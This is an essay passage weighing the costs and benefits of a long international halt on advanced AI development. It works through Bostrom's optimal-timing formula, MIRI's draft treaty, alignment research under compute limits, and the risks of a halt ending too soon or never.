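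In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) gives a short argument that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably lower the risk of extinction, because hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower it, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one. But smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that restricting access to HIA would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, so governments could not count on reserving it for a chosen team.

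A commenter on *New cause area*, a post proposing work on HIA, objects that enhancement might take 40 to 50 years, while AGI could arrive within 15. A halt would resolve this problem only if it lasted long enough, and a 40-year wait would span ten American presidential terms.

### Alignment research under the limits

Ordinary alignment research could continue during a halt. Researchers could study the largest existing models, look for ways to control them, and adjust them within the treaty's limit on post-training. Anthropic's experiments in teaching ethics to older Claude models could go on if each run stayed within that limit or the Technical Body granted an exception.

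The treaty's whitelist would be inconvenient because a monitored run could not use a new alignment method until the Technical Body had approved it. Methods that make a model safer can also make it more capable. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety, but it also helped turn language models into useful chatbots. Officials would have to decide whether the next method of this kind was alignment work or banned research.

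A bigger objection is that researchers may need stronger models to learn what matters for safety. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once they can study the system they are trying to make safe and use its help. In one of his illustrative scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25% a year for another year, and 5% a year after that. The first 16 months would cut the risk almost in half, which would take more than twelve years at 5% a year. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

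MIRI replies that nobody can tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so a plan to stop at the last safe moment could miss that moment. Bostrom's proposal to pause late also depends on rivals waiting, and he acknowledges that the leading company is probably only months ahead. Under MIRI's plan, a monitored project would eventually give researchers stronger models to study without a race, though this might take decades.

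### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom makes the most developed case against a long wait. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 1.9 billion would die during a thirty-year halt. An aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

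He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. With a chance *x* that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

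Waiting can be better still if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m₁* the rate after a successful launch. The wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If *t* comes out negative, they do best to launch at once.

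Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, so that *r* is 0.105. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40 and *m₁* at 1/1,400. Then

*t* = (1/0.105) × ln(0.5 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243) ≈ 9.4 years

By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would lower it by almost two percentage points, which no longer outweighs the roughly 2% of people who would die that year but would have survived the launch.

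The best length of wait depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years. If it removed only 1% a year, people alive today would do best to launch immediately, despite the 50% risk, because too many of them would die before research made much difference. Bostrom also finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. Better medicine would make waiting less harmful for everyone, and MIRI would keep specialised medical AI legal during a halt.

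However, Bostrom's death rate is too high for the near future, because many people alive now are young and will die decades from now. A constant rate of 1/40 implies 200 million deaths a year, while the actual number is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. With today's death rate, the best wait in the example is about 20 years instead of 9.4. The rate among people now living will rise as they age, so a realistic answer is between these two figures.

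### If future generations count

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction.

His formula can show how much this matters. If the aim is to give humanity the best chance of a long future, the relevant danger of waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity first, not that individuals die in the meantime. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year until a successful launch and zero afterwards, so *m₀* is 0.001 and *m₁* is zero. The table assumes throughout that research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year.

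| AI risk today | Best wait for people now alive, Bostrom's death rate | The same, today's death rate | Best wait for humanity's long-term survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 4.5 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 25 years | 43 years |

Anyone who gives future generations full weight therefore arrives at a halt of decades, as MIRI does, even if the risk is only 10%. The best launch date for people now alive and the best date for humanity's future are furthest apart when research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year, launching at once is best for people now alive, but waiting about 170 years is best for humanity's future.

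These waits depend on the other dangers humanity faces. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered pathogens, so a delay lowers the total risk only if AI is a large enough part of it. If the other threats came to 1% a year, the 38-year wait would shrink to 17 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk.

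In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whom many people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a substantial chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for moving fast. Bostrom replied that he does not consider his perspective the correct one, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

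Even under Bostrom's assumptions, someone who shared the MIRI leadership's 90% risk estimate would wait about 15 years. The calculation also supports MIRI's view that a short halt would help. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a five-year halt would remove about 41% of the risk, cutting a 50% risk to about 30%.

### When the limits lift

Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would leap ahead as soon as the pause ended and society would have no chance to adapt to the systems in between. The draft treaty's research ban would reduce this danger.

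A rough calculation suggests that the jump could be manageable. In 90 days, a site the size of Colossus 2 could perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 9,000 times the treaty's limit but less than five times the estimated size of the largest runs of 2026, an increase that normally takes about a year. If forbidden research had continued at a tenth of its old speed for twenty years, training would also be about nine times as efficient. Together these gains equal roughly a year and a half of normal progress. New chips, or several sites working together, would increase the jump. If the research had continued at half its old speed, training would be almost 60,000 times as efficient, but then the limits would have failed long before the halt ended.

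Governments could make the jump more gradual by raising the training limit in steps and studying the new models after each step. The early steps could be quick, because they would mostly reproduce models that people already had. Each step beyond the largest training runs of 2026 would need much more time. The draft contains no such schedule.

### Ending too soon or not at all

A halt may also collapse before anyone is ready. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against that of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Bostrom fears that development would continue only in the least cooperative countries or in members' covert programmes, so the least careful builder might finish first.

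The longer a halt is meant to last, the more likely it is to collapse early. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a 90% chance of lasting five years but only a 55% chance of lasting thirty. Barnett and Scher say that a halt would have to withstand changes in domestic politics better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after three years. They hope that secret research would become harder over time as the easy ideas ran out. Governments should still plan for an early end by first funding alignment work that could help within a few years, and only then enhancement programmes that need forty years.

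The opposite danger is that a temporary ban becomes permanent. Bostrom compares deciding to launch to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. If leaders are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may prefer to leave the risk to the next. Competition would normally prevent this, but a worldwide agreement is meant to suppress competition. MIRI does not want a permanent ban, but its draft would keep the halt in place whenever the two governments disagreed.

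An expiry date would reverse that default, and either government could then end the halt by refusing to renew it. MIRI would consider this far too risky, since extinction, unlike an unnecessary ban, cannot be reversed. A safer compromise would be to set a date for the monitored project to start unless both governments agree to postpone it, and to keep the ban on everyone else.
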